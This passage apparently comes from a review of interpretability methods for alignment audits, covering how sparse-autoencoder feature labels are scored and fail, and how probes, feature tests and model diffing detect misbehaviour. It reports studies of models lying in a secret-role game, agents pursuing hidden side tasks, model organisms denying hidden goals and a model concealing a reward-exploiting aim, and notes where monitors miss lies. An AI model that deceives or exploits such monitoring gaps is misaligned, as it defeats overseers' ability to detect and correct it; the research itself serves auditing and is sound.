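A scorer might also do well for reasons unrelated to the label. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) looked at fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts features and their labels. In active texts, the software marks the tokens where the feature is strong. In inactive texts, it marks a fixed number of tokens, which it calculates differently. The inactive texts have 3.6 marks on average and the active ones 1.9, so a scorer might tell them apart by counting marks.

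Chen wrote a rule that uses neither the label nor the words. It takes the fixed number and outputs "no" for any text with exactly that many marks and "yes" for every other text. Its balanced accuracy was 97%, compared with 84% for the language models that were given the labels. Those models don't seem to have been counting marks, and removing the clue barely changed the score of the one that Chen retested. But a score of 84% is hard to interpret when a rule that uses no information about the feature scores 97%.

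Chen recommends reporting each score next to that of the best such rule, and checking that the score drops sharply when the labels are shuffled among features. On texts cut at random points, simulation passed the second check, with an average correlation of 0.33 for the real labels and 0.01 for shuffled ones. The labels therefore did carry information on those texts, though the score was modest.

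Scores also depend on the sample of texts. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored the same features repeatedly, changing one part of the procedure at a time. Detection was the most stable test overall. Fuzzing scores shifted even when the researchers only reworded the label, even though fuzzing had agreed best with human ratings in the study by Paulo and colleagues. When they drew a new random sample of texts, the ten features with the highest detection scores did not reliably overlap with the previous ten. An auditor who wants to inspect only the best-labelled features should probably score features on several samples first.

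### What activates a feature and what the feature does

All these tests measure when a feature is active, but not its effect on the model's output, which can be quite different. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that is active mainly on text about competition in business and finance. Amplifying it makes the model write about war. Together, these observations suggest that the feature promotes the idea of war in social and business settings, as in "trade war" or "bidding war". A label based on only the input or only the output would have missed part of this meaning.

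The researchers compare two ways of getting at the output side. The cheaper one multiplies the feature's direction v by the matrix W_U, which the model uses to turn its final activation into a score for every possible next token:

w = W_U · LayerNorm(v)

LayerNorm is the rescaling the model applies just before this step. The tokens with the highest values in w are the ones the feature promotes most, and a language model writes a label from a list of the tokens with the highest and lowest values. The other method amplifies the feature on 32 random prompts and lists the tokens whose scores change most.

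For the input test of a label, Gur-Arieh and colleagues had a model write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The label passed if the first group activated the feature more strongly on average. For the output test, they generated texts while amplifying the feature and, separately, two random features. A judge then had to pick the set of texts that matched the label. Labels written from activating texts usually did better on the input test, and labels written from promoted tokens did better on the output test, often by a wide margin. Labels based on both kinds of evidence generally did best on both tests.

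Some features are hard to interpret from their inputs alone. EleutherAI describes one in Pythia, a small open model, that is active on assorted function words and punctuation marks, in which the labelling model found no pattern. But the tokens that the feature promotes include "her", "she" and "herself", so it seems to make female pronouns more likely. Detection would be an unfair test of the label "promotes female pronouns", since the scorer would have to work out where Pythia was about to use one.

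Paulo and colleagues propose a score for such cases. It measures how much more probable a label z becomes, in the eyes of a scorer model, after reading text that the model generated with the feature amplified:

S = average of log p(z | steered text) − average of log p(z | ordinary text)

A strong enough intervention can make any feature's effect easy to describe, for instance by making the model repeat one word, so the comparison is fair only between interventions of equal strength. Features with low fuzzing scores tended to score slightly higher on how easily their effects could be described. Some features that look meaningless from the texts that activate them therefore have effects that are easy to describe.

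Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, use neither texts nor labelling models. They compare the feature's encoder direction with the model's table of token lists to find the tokens most likely to activate it, and multiply its decoder direction by W_U to find the tokens it promotes. They call a feature semantic if its top tokens are similar in spelling and in how the model represents their meaning, and if its effect is concentrated on a few of them. One feature in Gemma 2 9B promotes "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled".

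On the output side, about a quarter of the features in two Gemma 2 models passed. That share depends on the thresholds, which the researchers set by inspecting examples and using the median of one layer. The predictions held up when the researchers removed features. In 88–100% of pairs, removing a semantic feature changed the score of its top token more than removing a comparable non-semantic feature did.

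Many other features affect attention. Some change which earlier tokens a token attends to, and others make later tokens more likely to attend to it. Removing one of these features changed the attention pattern far more than removing a comparison feature. Such a feature can have a precise function without matching any word on either side, like the counter in a computer program in Smith's example. A label such as "makes later tokens more likely to attend to this one" might be accurate, but it would do little to help an auditor judge whether the model was misbehaving.

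### Writing a label from the direction alone

In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) train a language model to label a feature from its decoder direction alone. They rescale the direction and add it to the model's activations partway through its layers, as in steering, while the model processes a fixed request for an explanation. They train the later layers to produce the feature's existing label from Neuronpedia. The training set contains 12,000 to 48,000 features whose labels another model has judged coherent, specific and consistent with their example texts. After training, the model can label a new feature without searching through any texts, even if the feature is never active in the available texts.

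A judge model scores these labels by whether they agree with the ones on Neuronpedia. The largest model's labels agreed for 56% of 1,000 features sampled from the whole dictionary and strictly filtered for quality. The smallest model's labels, for features in a late layer, agreed about 7% of the time. As Meng and colleagues acknowledge, agreement doesn't establish that a label is correct, because the Neuronpedia labels are themselves inferred from example texts. If those labels tend to miss what features do to the output, a system trained to reproduce them may well miss it too. Its training also includes no examples where the right answer is that a feature has no clear meaning. Auditors should therefore be wary of a fluent label for a feature that has never been tested on text.

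### Testing coherence without a label

A low label score can mean that the feature has no pattern, that the labelling model missed the pattern, or that the pattern doesn't fit into a short phrase. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, avoid this problem by not writing a label. They show a judge four texts on which the feature is active and one on which it isn't, and ask which one doesn't belong. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

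The two researchers took the test themselves on 105 features of a small model and were right 64% of the time on average. They scored over 80% on a third of the features and under 30% on one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores correlated strongly with theirs, at 0.83, so language models can run the test on many more features. A version that needs less computation uses a small model to turn each text into a list of numbers, then checks whether the lists for active texts are closer to one another than to those for inactive texts.

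A feature can score as coherent on the test even when no phrase captures it, because the judge only has to compare the texts with one another. Suppose the five texts are a polite rejection letter, a doctor's careful answer, a review that praises only the lighting, a friend's excuse for missing a wedding, and a weather forecast. Most people would quickly pick out the forecast, even if they couldn't say what the other four share. OpenAI had already warned in 2023 that some neurons might represent concepts that people have no words for. The grandmasters who improved at AlphaZero's chess concepts without seeing labels may have relied on the same ability to recognize what examples share without naming it.

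Passing the test is a fairly weak result. It shows that a feature's texts have something in common, but not what they share or how specific it is. The four passages would look just as coherent if the feature responded to all personal writing, since the forecast would still stand out. The judge might also identify the fifth text by its marked tokens, which are random, whereas those in the four real examples mark where the feature is active.

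Researchers must also decide what counts as passing the test. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies it to a model that predicts the structures of biological molecules. Of 141 features, 61 did better than chance by the usual statistical standard, but about seven of the 141 would pass by luck even if none had a pattern. The study therefore counts a feature as interpretable only if the judge is right at least half the time.

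A variant of the test checks whether a feature means the same thing when it is weakly active as when it is strongly active. All five texts activate the feature, but one does so at a different strength. If strength made no difference to the content, the judge could only guess, and would be right 20% of the time. When four texts came from the strongest tenth and one from the weakest, Llama 3.1 70B found the odd one 51% of the time. A label written from the strongest texts may therefore not apply to the weak activity an auditor sees in a transcript.

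### Features that get no label

Paulo and colleagues' pipeline labels every feature it has enough texts for and uses low scores to identify bad labels. Other pipelines can leave a feature unlabeled. In *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders*, Shin and Kim (2026) label features of a model that turns sentences into lists of numbers for search. They first discard features whose directions overlap too much with others. For each remaining feature, they give GPT-4o-mini the ten sentences that activate it most strongly and ask whether the sentences have something clear in common. If not, the feature is marked "Unlabelable". Otherwise, GPT-4o-mini writes a label and assigns a category, such as topic or syntax.

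Refusing to label a feature is more honest than inventing a vague label, but the decision depends on one model's reading of ten sentences and on what counts as a common theme. One of Shin and Kim's features is active on a Dutch football club, a British warship and a hero of the Trojan War. These share only the name Ajax, and the feature appears in the paper under that name with a note that it has several meanings. A stricter judge could have refused to label it. The Pythia feature that promotes female pronouns would probably also fail the check, since the texts that activate it look unrelated.

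"Unlabelable" therefore means that a particular model found no pattern in a particular sample of inputs. Before setting such a feature aside, an auditor can look at the tokens it promotes, try examples that activate it more weakly, or ask a judge to pick the odd one out from a set of examples. If none of these reveals a pattern, the feature may be a by-product of the SAE. A feature that passes the odd-one-out test but still has no label is a better use of a person's time, because there is probably a pattern to find.

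## How accurate feature labels are

Researchers usually score a feature's label on a small set of texts, often with the feature active on half of them and inactive on the rest. They have also tested labels more strictly by writing new texts to fit them, changing the model's activations and asking people to judge the labels. Many labels pass these stricter tests, but a high score only weakly predicts which ones will.

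### The best-scoring labels for neurons

The first thorough check of label accuracy, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023), examined the labels GPT-4 wrote for neurons in GPT-2 XL. It sampled 300 neurons at random from those whose labels had scored at least 0.8, roughly the top 0.6% of all neurons.

The researchers tested each label in two ways. First, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the label and put each into a sentence. On average, the neuron was active on 64% of these words or phrases (a precision of 0.64). Second, the researchers collected texts that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether the activating words fit the label. Only half did (a recall of 0.50). For example, a neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia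 and the Declaration of Independence.

Labels with higher original scores were no more accurate in the new test. The correlation between the original score and the new F1 score was −0.1, but a correlation would be hard to detect because all the original scores lie between 0.8 and 1. The original score was based on only ten texts, five that activated the neuron most strongly and five random ones. Random texts rarely show that a label is too broad.

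Huang and colleagues also tested whether neurons had the effects that their labels suggested. GPT-2 XL completes "The capital of Canada is" with "Ottawa". If a group of neurons represents location, giving those neurons the values they have for another country should change the answer to that country's capital. Groups chosen by their labels changed the model's answers about as often as random groups did, except in tasks about numbers. Groups chosen because their activity tracked the relevant words had much larger effects, so neurons with the right effects existed, but the labels didn't help to find them.

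These figures probably don't carry over to sparse autoencoders (SAEs), whose features tend to be easier to label than neurons.

### Features that miss texts like their own examples

An SAE feature can have a good label and still be inactive on many of the texts that the label describes. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) looked for such features in a dictionary of about a million features for Gemma 2 2B. They chose not to use the labels in the test. Instead, GPT-4.1-mini read 15 short passages that activated a feature and wrote ten new ones like them. If the originals were all about watermelons, the new ones would be too. A feature's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that activate it.

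Most features were active on more than half of the new passages. But of the 1,347 features whose labels scored at least 0.9, 82 were active on half or fewer, and 23 of those on a fifth or fewer. Across all 2,061 features tested, the correlation between label score and sensitivity was only 0.24.

The new passages might have been bad imitations, so people compared some of them with the originals without knowing which were which. They rated 62 passages that had failed to activate a feature and found 79% indistinguishable from the feature's real examples, compared with 83% of passages that did activate it.

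About 6% of the well-labelled features had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less. This figure covers only fairly common features with simple triggers. The researchers started with 10,000 features and dropped those with fewer than 15 examples in 2 million tokens and those that often stopped responding when the passages were shortened. The sensitivity of the excluded features is unknown, and a feature for a rare hidden behaviour would probably be one of them.

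Average sensitivity was lower in larger dictionaries, at 0.85–0.87 with a million features compared with 0.92–0.94 with 65,000. One known cause is feature absorption, in which a specific feature activates in place of a general one on some inputs. *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a feature for words that start with S, which may be inactive on "short" and "small" because those words have features of their own. Training encourages this for the same reason that it favoured "bear" over furriness and size: one combined entry is penalised less than two separate ones. When Jin and colleagues added a penalty that made absorption less common, label scores barely changed, so the scores apparently don't reflect these gaps very well.

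### The coffee feature and the coffin

In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) examined features of Llama 3.1 8B one at a time, using public SAEs with about 32,000 features for each of the model's 32 layers. They began with feature 9463 in layer 18, labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms", which behaves as its label suggests. It is active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese. When they amplified it, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita.

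A feature in layer 29 labeled "references to coffee" responds to the letters "coff", including those in "coffin". When the researchers strongly suppressed it, the model finished a sentence about a funeral with words like "casket" and avoided "coffin". Two other features, in layers 6 and 19, have the same label, but the three differ in which words of a passage about coffee activate them and in how they change the model's output.

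Layer 18 alone has five coffee features, with labels such as "references to cafés and coffee culture". The researchers chose ten terms to fit each label and measured how active all five features were on every term, adjusting for how active each feature is in general. The feature with the matching label was the most active for only two of the five sets of terms. An auditor who searches for a feature by its label could easily pick the wrong one.

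The researchers chose these cases to illustrate problems, so the cases don't show how common the problems are. The model has more than 150 features with labels that mention coffee, and many of those labels may be accurate.

### Checking models' judgements against people's

Language models write most labels and also score them, so the same mistakes may affect both the labels and the scores. Results from comparisons with people have varied widely, partly because people were judging different things.

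Jin and colleagues had GPT-5-mini use labels to predict whether features were active on new texts, and three people did the same for 30 features. The model's answers matched theirs 97.3% of the time, with a correlation of 0.74. This suggests that models apply labels much as people do, but it is weak evidence that the labels are right, because people and models will make the same wrong predictions from a label that is too broad.

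*From Input to Output* (2026) tests an AI agent that labels both what activates a feature and what the feature does. Two people rated how plausible the agent's interpretations were for 40 features. One rater's pass-or-fail verdicts matched the system's own score on 38 features, and the other's matched on 37. But plausible labels can still be wrong. For example, anyone who had seen only passages about coffee would find "references to coffee" a plausible label for the "coff" feature.

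People and models agreed much less when deciding which features were valid. In *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026), a large Qwen3 model and three psychologists separately judged 723 candidates in a search for features that represent abstract concepts. The psychologists settled their disagreements by discussion.

| | Psychologists accepted | Psychologists rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Model accepted | 103 | 183 |
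| Model rejected | 35 | 402 |

The model accepted 75% of the features that the psychologists accepted, but the psychologists rejected 64% of the features that the model accepted. They agreed on 70% of all candidates, compared with the 56% expected by chance. The paper concludes that models are useful assistants and that people still need to check their work. That seems fair for building a shortlist. In an audit, the 35 features that the psychologists accepted and the model rejected would be a bigger worry than the 183 extra ones the model accepted, since nobody would look at the rejected features again.

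Even broad categories cause some disagreement. For *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography* (2026), GPT-4 sorted features into types such as semantic and syntactic, and two graduate students checked 500 features per layer. The students disagreed with GPT-4 on 14% of the features overall and moved 11% of those it had called semantic to another type. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.58 for the category that includes uninterpretable features and between 0.74 and 0.83 for the others.

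### High scores for partly random features

Even an accurate label doesn't show that the model uses the feature. Korznikov and colleagues tested this by training SAEs on Gemma 2 2B while keeping some of the SAEs' parts at or near random values. If label scores measured how well an SAE found the model's own concepts, these SAEs should have scored far lower than ordinary ones.

In the mildest version, each feature's direction started at random, and training could move it only a limited distance. In a detection test on 200 features from each SAE, the labels were 90% accurate for the ordinary SAE and 87% for the partly random one. Some features in the SAEs with restricted training had sensible labels, such as "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals".

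The "partly random" features could still learn a good deal, however. The cosine similarity between each feature's final direction and its random starting direction had to stay at 0.8 or above. A direction at that limit is 0.8 times the random start plus 0.6 times a perpendicular direction that training chose, and the learned part may give the feature its meaning. A stricter version fixed the encoder's directions at random, so that training could adjust only how strongly each feature had to respond before it counted as active. About 30% of those features had labels that scored above 0.7, which is surprisingly many for random directions but far fewer than an ordinary SAE would have.

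Other tests gave similar results. One measures whether changing an SAE's features can make a model place Paris in Japan while still saying that people there speak French. The partly random SAEs scored 0.73 and the ordinary ones 0.72, while SAEs with fully random directions scored only about 0.6. Another test looks for the single feature that best detects a given concept, such as positive sentiment. The partly random SAEs reached 69% accuracy and the ordinary ones 72%, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers suspect that in a dictionary of tens of thousands of features, some will match almost any concept by chance. An auditor who searches such a dictionary for "deception" will probably also find a feature that seems to match.

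Korznikov and colleagues present these results as a criticism of the tests, not of SAEs. The tests may not be sensitive enough to tell a good SAE from a bad one. Chanin, in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, examined the standard collection of SAE tests and found two of its measures too unreliable to use. The others were noisier, and worse at distinguishing between SAEs, than researchers had assumed. Whether the tests or the SAEs are at fault, a label score of 0.9 is evidence that the label predicts the feature's activity on texts like those in the test, but only weak evidence that the feature plays any part in how the model works.

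### Features labelled "deception"

For an alignment audit, the labels that matter most are ones like "deception". *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) checked whether features with such labels were active while a model was lying. The models played a game in which each player secretly belongs to one of two sides. The model leads the hidden minority, and when the other players demand to know its side, an honest answer would probably lose it the game.

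In a game with secret roles, Gemma 2 lied about which side it was on. In most of its lies, the features labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts" were inactive. They were also inactive on selected examples of a model hiding insider trading. The only expected feature that was reliably active had a label about secrecy in interactions. An auditor would want to know whether it was also active when a model answered honestly, because the game's roles are secret either way. The study is small, and its findings are presented as preliminary.

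The four inactive features may have been labelled correctly. A feature can respond accurately to text about politicians who lie and have nothing to do with whether the model itself is lying. The sentence "I am a Liberal" doesn't mention deception, and its words are the same whether or not it is true. If so, the mistake would be to assume that a feature labelled for a topic shows what the model is doing.

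Features chosen for their link to reasoning have a similar weakness. In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested features that are more active on reasoning than on other text. They inserted words typical of reasoning into text without reasoning, and had a language model search for counterexamples. The features were active on text without reasoning and inactive on reasoning written in a different style. None qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. A deception feature found by contrasting honest and dishonest text could also depend on a few telltale words, and so miss lies that don't contain them.

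### What each kind of error does to an audit

A label that is too broad covers texts on which the feature is inactive, so it can give false reassurance. An auditor who trusts the label "harmful requests" will assume that a harmful request is harmless if the feature doesn't activate on it, and nothing in the results will show the mistake.

A label that is too narrow leaves out some of what activates the feature. Ronge and colleagues found that a feature labelled "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences" is also active when a photographer adjusts a camera's exposure. An auditor using it to watch for hazards would get false alarms, but could easily dismiss them by reading the text. A narrow label is worse when it leads an auditor to overlook a feature. Feature 30277 was active on both chemistry terms and film recommendations. It could easily have been labelled as only about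 chemistry, and an auditor reading a list of labels would then have had no reason to examine it.

A label can be both too broad and too narrow. For example, the feature labeled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" is inactive on the word "coffee" by itself but active on "cup of poison".

Some labels fit a feature's strong activity but not its weak activity. Anthropic's researchers warned in 2023 that "some polysemanticity may be hiding in low activations", meaning that a feature that seems to have one meaning when strongly active may have several when weakly active. Ronge and colleagues report an extreme case, a layer 15 feature that is labelled as being about climate change but is active on almost 97% of tokens. Even if the label fits the feature's strongest examples, nearly all of its activity must have some other cause.

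An auditor could ignore activity below some threshold, but would then miss some real cases. Strong activity can also be misleading, because some features are most active on the marker that opens every text. One of these is labeled "monetary values and financial information". Its peak activity is unrelated to money, yet steering with it changes the model's output in the way the label suggests.

A label can also correctly describe what activates a feature but not what the feature does. Llama 3.1 completes "My favorite sport is" with baseball. When Ronge and colleagues amplified a feature labelled "mentions of tennis and related terms", the answer became soccer. They had to double the strength to get tennis. Another feature, labelled "references to pigeons and airborne topics", is active on "Racing Pigeon". When they amplified it and asked for an example of a bird, the model named the American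 robin at every strength they tried. They also cite measurements by Anthropic showing that how strongly a feature is active is a poor predictor of how much the output depends on it.

This last error does little harm if the auditor only wants to detect something. It matters when a developer suppresses a feature because of its label and assumes the behaviour is gone. The developer has to test the behaviour itself.

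### Is the labeller or the feature at fault?

Defenders of SAEs can object that many of these errors come from the labelling model, not the features. The "coff" feature has an accurate short description, "words containing 'coff'", which the labelling model did not produce. "The word 'exposure'" would have covered both the hazard and camera uses. If the features are sound, better labelling should solve the problem.

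Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, found that automatic labels tend to be too broad and to overlook features with several meanings. They exposed these errors by testing labels on sentences that don't activate a feature but resemble ones that do. Labels improved when the labelling model listed a feature's meanings as separate components, and when it revised its label over several rounds.

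Tian and colleagues also found signs of bad labelling. Features with high sensitivity but low label scores mostly looked readable when the researchers inspected them. In early trials, GPT wrote new texts from example passages, and adding the automatic label made those texts less likely to activate the feature. The researchers attributed this to labels that were too general and imprecise.

But a better labeller couldn't have helped with the 82 well-labelled features that were inactive on at least half of the new passages. The test didn't use labels, and people could rarely tell the failed passages from real examples, so the features themselves are patchy. A label could still describe such a feature accurately by listing the exceptions, as in "words that start with S, except 'short' and 'small'". Someone would first have to find the exceptions, though, and a label with fifty of them wouldn't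 be much use.

Writing labels in ordinary language introduces further errors. Huang and colleagues ask whether the label "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" includes question marks. More than 30% of the neuron labels contain the phrase "related to", which doesn't specify how close the relation has to be. Two auditors could therefore follow the same label correctly and make different predictions. A stricter format for labels would help, whatever the quality of the feature.

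The objection is therefore partly right, but nobody has measured how much of the total error better labelling would remove. An auditor can test whether a single feature's errors come from its label. If a revised label correctly predicts the feature's activity on new texts, including close negatives, the old label caused the errors. If the feature stays inactive on texts that people can't distinguish from the examples that activate it, rewording the label won't make the feature a reliable detector, and the auditor needs a different feature or a combination of several.

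## Detecting misbehaviour with unnamed internal signals

When no single feature reliably indicates misbehaviour, an auditor can combine all the numbers in an activation into one score without labelling any of them. Researchers can also find unnamed signals by testing every feature in a dictionary for a difference between two sets of transcripts, comparing a model with an earlier version of itself, or looking for a direction that satisfies a logical rule. Someone still has to supply meaning by choosing the examples, choosing the model to compare with, or interpreting the result, and many of the failures begin at these steps.

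### Training a probe on contrasting examples

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations. To build one, an auditor collects transcripts with and without the misbehaviour and records the activation h at a chosen layer and token in each. The auditor then fits a list of weights w and a constant b so that the score

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

is close to 1 for transcripts with the misbehaviour and close to 0 for the others. With h = (2, 1, 3), w = (1, −1, 0.5) and b = −1, the sum w·h + b is 1.5 and the score is 0.82. Finally, the auditor tests the probe on new transcripts and chooses the score above which it will raise an alarm.

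Researchers usually report a probe's AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a random transcript with the misbehaviour scores higher than a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1.

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect statements that a model believes to be false. It's hard to establish what a model believes, so their 163,016 training transcripts use falsehoods that contradict either something earlier in the same transcript or a well-known fact. In many of them, the model gives an honest or dishonest answer, the user asks "Did you answer accurately?", and the model replies "Yes" or "No". "Yes" is a lie after a dishonest answer but not after an honest one, so a probe can't succeed using the reply's wording alone.

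The researchers then used the probes to monitor AI agents, some of which had instructions to carry out a hidden side task. After each agent action, the researchers inserted a question about whether the agent had done anything the user didn't ask for, and compared the probe's scores for the replies "Yes" and "No". On the SHADE-Arena task collection, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987. The best language model that read the agent's actions, but not its reasoning, reached 0.977 and cost far more to run. On longer tasks, the general question caused false alarms, so the researchers asked specifically about a hidden side task, which an auditor would have to suspect already in order to ask about it.

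Probes can also detect lies that nobody could detect from the text. Hollinsworth and colleagues had two model organisms deny having the same hidden goal, which only one of them had. The researchers removed the models' reasoning so that the transcripts had the same structure. The probe distinguished the lies from the true denials with an AUROC of 0.995, catching 94% of the lies with a 3% false alarm rate. It might have picked up some other difference between the two models, but this is less likely because, in another test, probes distinguished transcripts about a model's real hidden goal from transcripts about other goals with an AUROC of up to 0.997. An earlier study had found probes ineffective in this setting, so the result seems to depend heavily on training data and probe design.

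A probe with a high AUROC can still miss much of the misbehaviour when its threshold is set to keep false alarms tolerable. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsification by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the transcripts with falsification when the threshold flagged 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when the threshold flagged 1%. The agents were Gemini models, and the probe used activations from a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed their transcripts. The probe therefore detected falsification that was visible in the text, which is easier than detecting information present only in the agent's internals.

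The examples used to fit a probe also determine what its score means. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) set up a game in which the prompt gives a model a secret number, 0 or 1. The model should tell an ally the true number and a rival the other one. Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B until it lied to every rival, then fitted a probe for the secret number using only conversations with allies. On conversations with rivals, this probe had an AUROC of 0.006, so it ranked nearly every pair the wrong way round. A probe fitted on conversations with both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same activations. An auditor who had only the first probe might wrongly conclude that the model had hidden the truth or stopped representing it.

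With allies, the true number is always the same as the answer the game requires, so the examples can't settle which of the two the probe measures. With rivals, they are always opposite. The AUROC of the probe as a detector of the truth and its AUROC as a detector of the required answer must therefore add up to one:

0.006 + 0.994 = 1

Ordinary validation wouldn't reveal the problem. In Llama 3.1 8B, two probes that were both 100% accurate on new conversations with allies had AUROCs of 0.080 and 0.986 on the same conversations with rivals. Jayabahu notes that the probe fitted on both kinds of conversation also had about twice as many training examples, and that the prompt states the secret number. Because the number is in the prompt, the experiment doesn't show that a probe could recover a fact the model had to work out for itself.

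Developers already use probes on real traffic, mainly to detect users who ask for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that existing probe designs failed on inputs much longer than the training examples. Fixing this took new designs and more varied training data. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026), a language model supplies the training labels, and the passages it leaves unlabelled are left out of both training and evaluation. If that model misses some kind of misuse, the probe probably will too, and the evaluation won't show it.

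### Testing every feature in a dictionary

A probe gives one score, and its weights are hard to inspect. An auditor who wants to know which parts of the activation matter can test the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) one at a time. The auditor runs two sets of transcripts through the model, records the strength of every feature, and looks for features that are stronger in one set than the other.

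Sheshadri and colleagues found feature 30277, the "chemistry" feature, in the model they had trained to exploit reward models' biases. They ranked features by total strength at the start of the model's replies, rather than comparing two sets. The feature is active when the model recommends films, adds needless decimal places, puts a country's population in brackets or turns a comparison into a list. In the invented documents that taught the model about the biases, it is active where the text describes each one. The researchers infer that the model learned a common mechanism behind these different habits.

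The SAE came from the original model and had not been trained on the invented documents. That is encouraging for auditors, who may have only a standard public SAE. But ranking features by total strength uses no baseline, so any feature that is strong in most replies will rank highly. The researchers didn't test whether an auditor unaware of the biases could pick this feature out of the top 20.

A later analysis of the same model made a proper comparison, using 3,573 pairs of replies to the same prompts. In each pair, one reply concealed the model's aim and the other confessed it. The analysis averaged each reply's layer 50 activations over all its tokens and ran the average through the SAE. It then calculated a p-value for each of the 65,536 features. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if there is no real difference.

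Testing so many features produces a flood of false hits. Researchers often treat a p-value below 0.05 as significant. If concealment and confession didn't differ at all, the expected number of features passing that threshold would be

65,536 × 0.05 ≈ 3,277

An auditor could pick a few dozen of these, study their strongest examples and construct a convincing story about deception. The Bonferroni correction prevents this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests:

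0.05 / 65,536 ≈ 0.00000076

With this threshold, the chance of even one false hit in the whole dictionary is at most 5%. Forty-three features reportedly passed, all of them stronger during concealment. The count may be slightly too high, because one of the five features listed as examples has a p-value of 0.0000045, about six times the limit. Even so, chance can't explain most of the hits. Feature 6725, for example, has a p-value of about 5 × 10⁻³⁰.

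It is less clear what the features detect. Feature 6725 is often active on stock phrases such as "As an AI language model", and feature 53054 on praise for the user's question. Replies that dodge a question tend to contain such phrases, so these features might respond to evasive wording in any text, whether or not the model is concealing anything. The code also gave the model each finished reply without the question, so the model was processing existing text rather than generating a reply that could conceal its aim. When the analysis included the whole conversation, the difference disappeared.

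Running the same replies through the original model helps separate these explanations. In that model, the difference for feature 53054 was half as large (0.020 instead of 0.040), and the difference for feature 33404 fell from 0.017 to almost zero. The words were identical, so training must have changed how the model represents them. This makes feature 33404 a better candidate than 53054 for a sign of the hidden aim, though nobody has tested whether either affects the model's behaviour. Obtaining the 3,573 confessions also required a version of the model that would confess or a writer who knew the secret, and an auditor investigating an unknown flaw would have neither.

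The Bonferroni correction is strict, and it can discard real but weaker signals. An auditor who can tolerate some false hits can instead limit their share among the selected features, which statisticians call the false discovery rate. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, does this by creating a decoy for each feature. The decoys imitate the way the features vary together, but they contain no extra information about the labels. A classifier then receives all the features and decoys, and each feature gets the score

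W = |weight of the feature| − |weight of its decoy|

If a feature is irrelevant, W is as likely to be negative as positive. We can therefore estimate how many irrelevant features have W above, for example, 0.2 by counting the features with W below −0.2. Enkhbayar applied this to features that might distinguish positive from negative film reviews, with a target of 10% false discoveries. The method selected 129 of 512 features, so about 13 of them may be false discoveries. But the 512 were the most active of 32,768 features, so the test probably left out most of the rarely active ones.

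Neither correction shows that a feature causes anything. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, asked Gemma 2 9B to complete "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Deleting the feature ranked first for association with the task barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while deleting the one ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. Across four models, linear probes correctly predicted the direction of change in only 17–35% of deletions that had any effect. Gradients, which measure how the output responds to a tiny change in the activation, were correct in 91–97%.

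### Comparing two versions of a model

Probes and feature tests require examples of the misbehaviour. Model diffing compares the internals of two versions of a model to find what training changed, so it can start from text unrelated to the misbehaviour, but the auditor needs the earlier version of the model.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran the original and retrained versions of a model on 10,000 passages of ordinary text. At the middle layer, they subtracted one activation from the other and averaged the result over all the passages, separately for each of the first five token positions:

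δⱼ = average of (hⱼ in the retrained model − hⱼ in the original model)

The result is one unnamed direction for each position j. To interpret each direction, the researchers inserted it into a prompt that makes the model repeat a word, and recorded which words the model produced. They also added the direction to the retrained model's activations and read the text it generated. One Qwen model had acquired a preference for cats from training only on lists of numbers. Its directions produced the words "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers amplified one of them and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the reply was about coffee for cat lovers.

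An AI agent built on GPT-5 received these words and texts for 33 model organisms and could send five prompts to both versions of each model. It identified the general subject of the training for 91% of them. An agent with 50 prompts but no internal evidence identified it for 39%. On specific details, the agent with internal evidence scored at least 4 out of 5 for 30% of the organisms, compared with 1% for the other agent.

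However, these organisms were unusually easy cases. Each organism's training examples shared a theme, and Minder and colleagues argue that the models overfitted by representing that theme constantly, even on unrelated text. They tested this by replacing the retrained model's activation along δ with the original model's. The retrained models then predicted their special training data less well. Two of the three also predicted ordinary text better, as expected if the constant signal were a side effect of narrow training.

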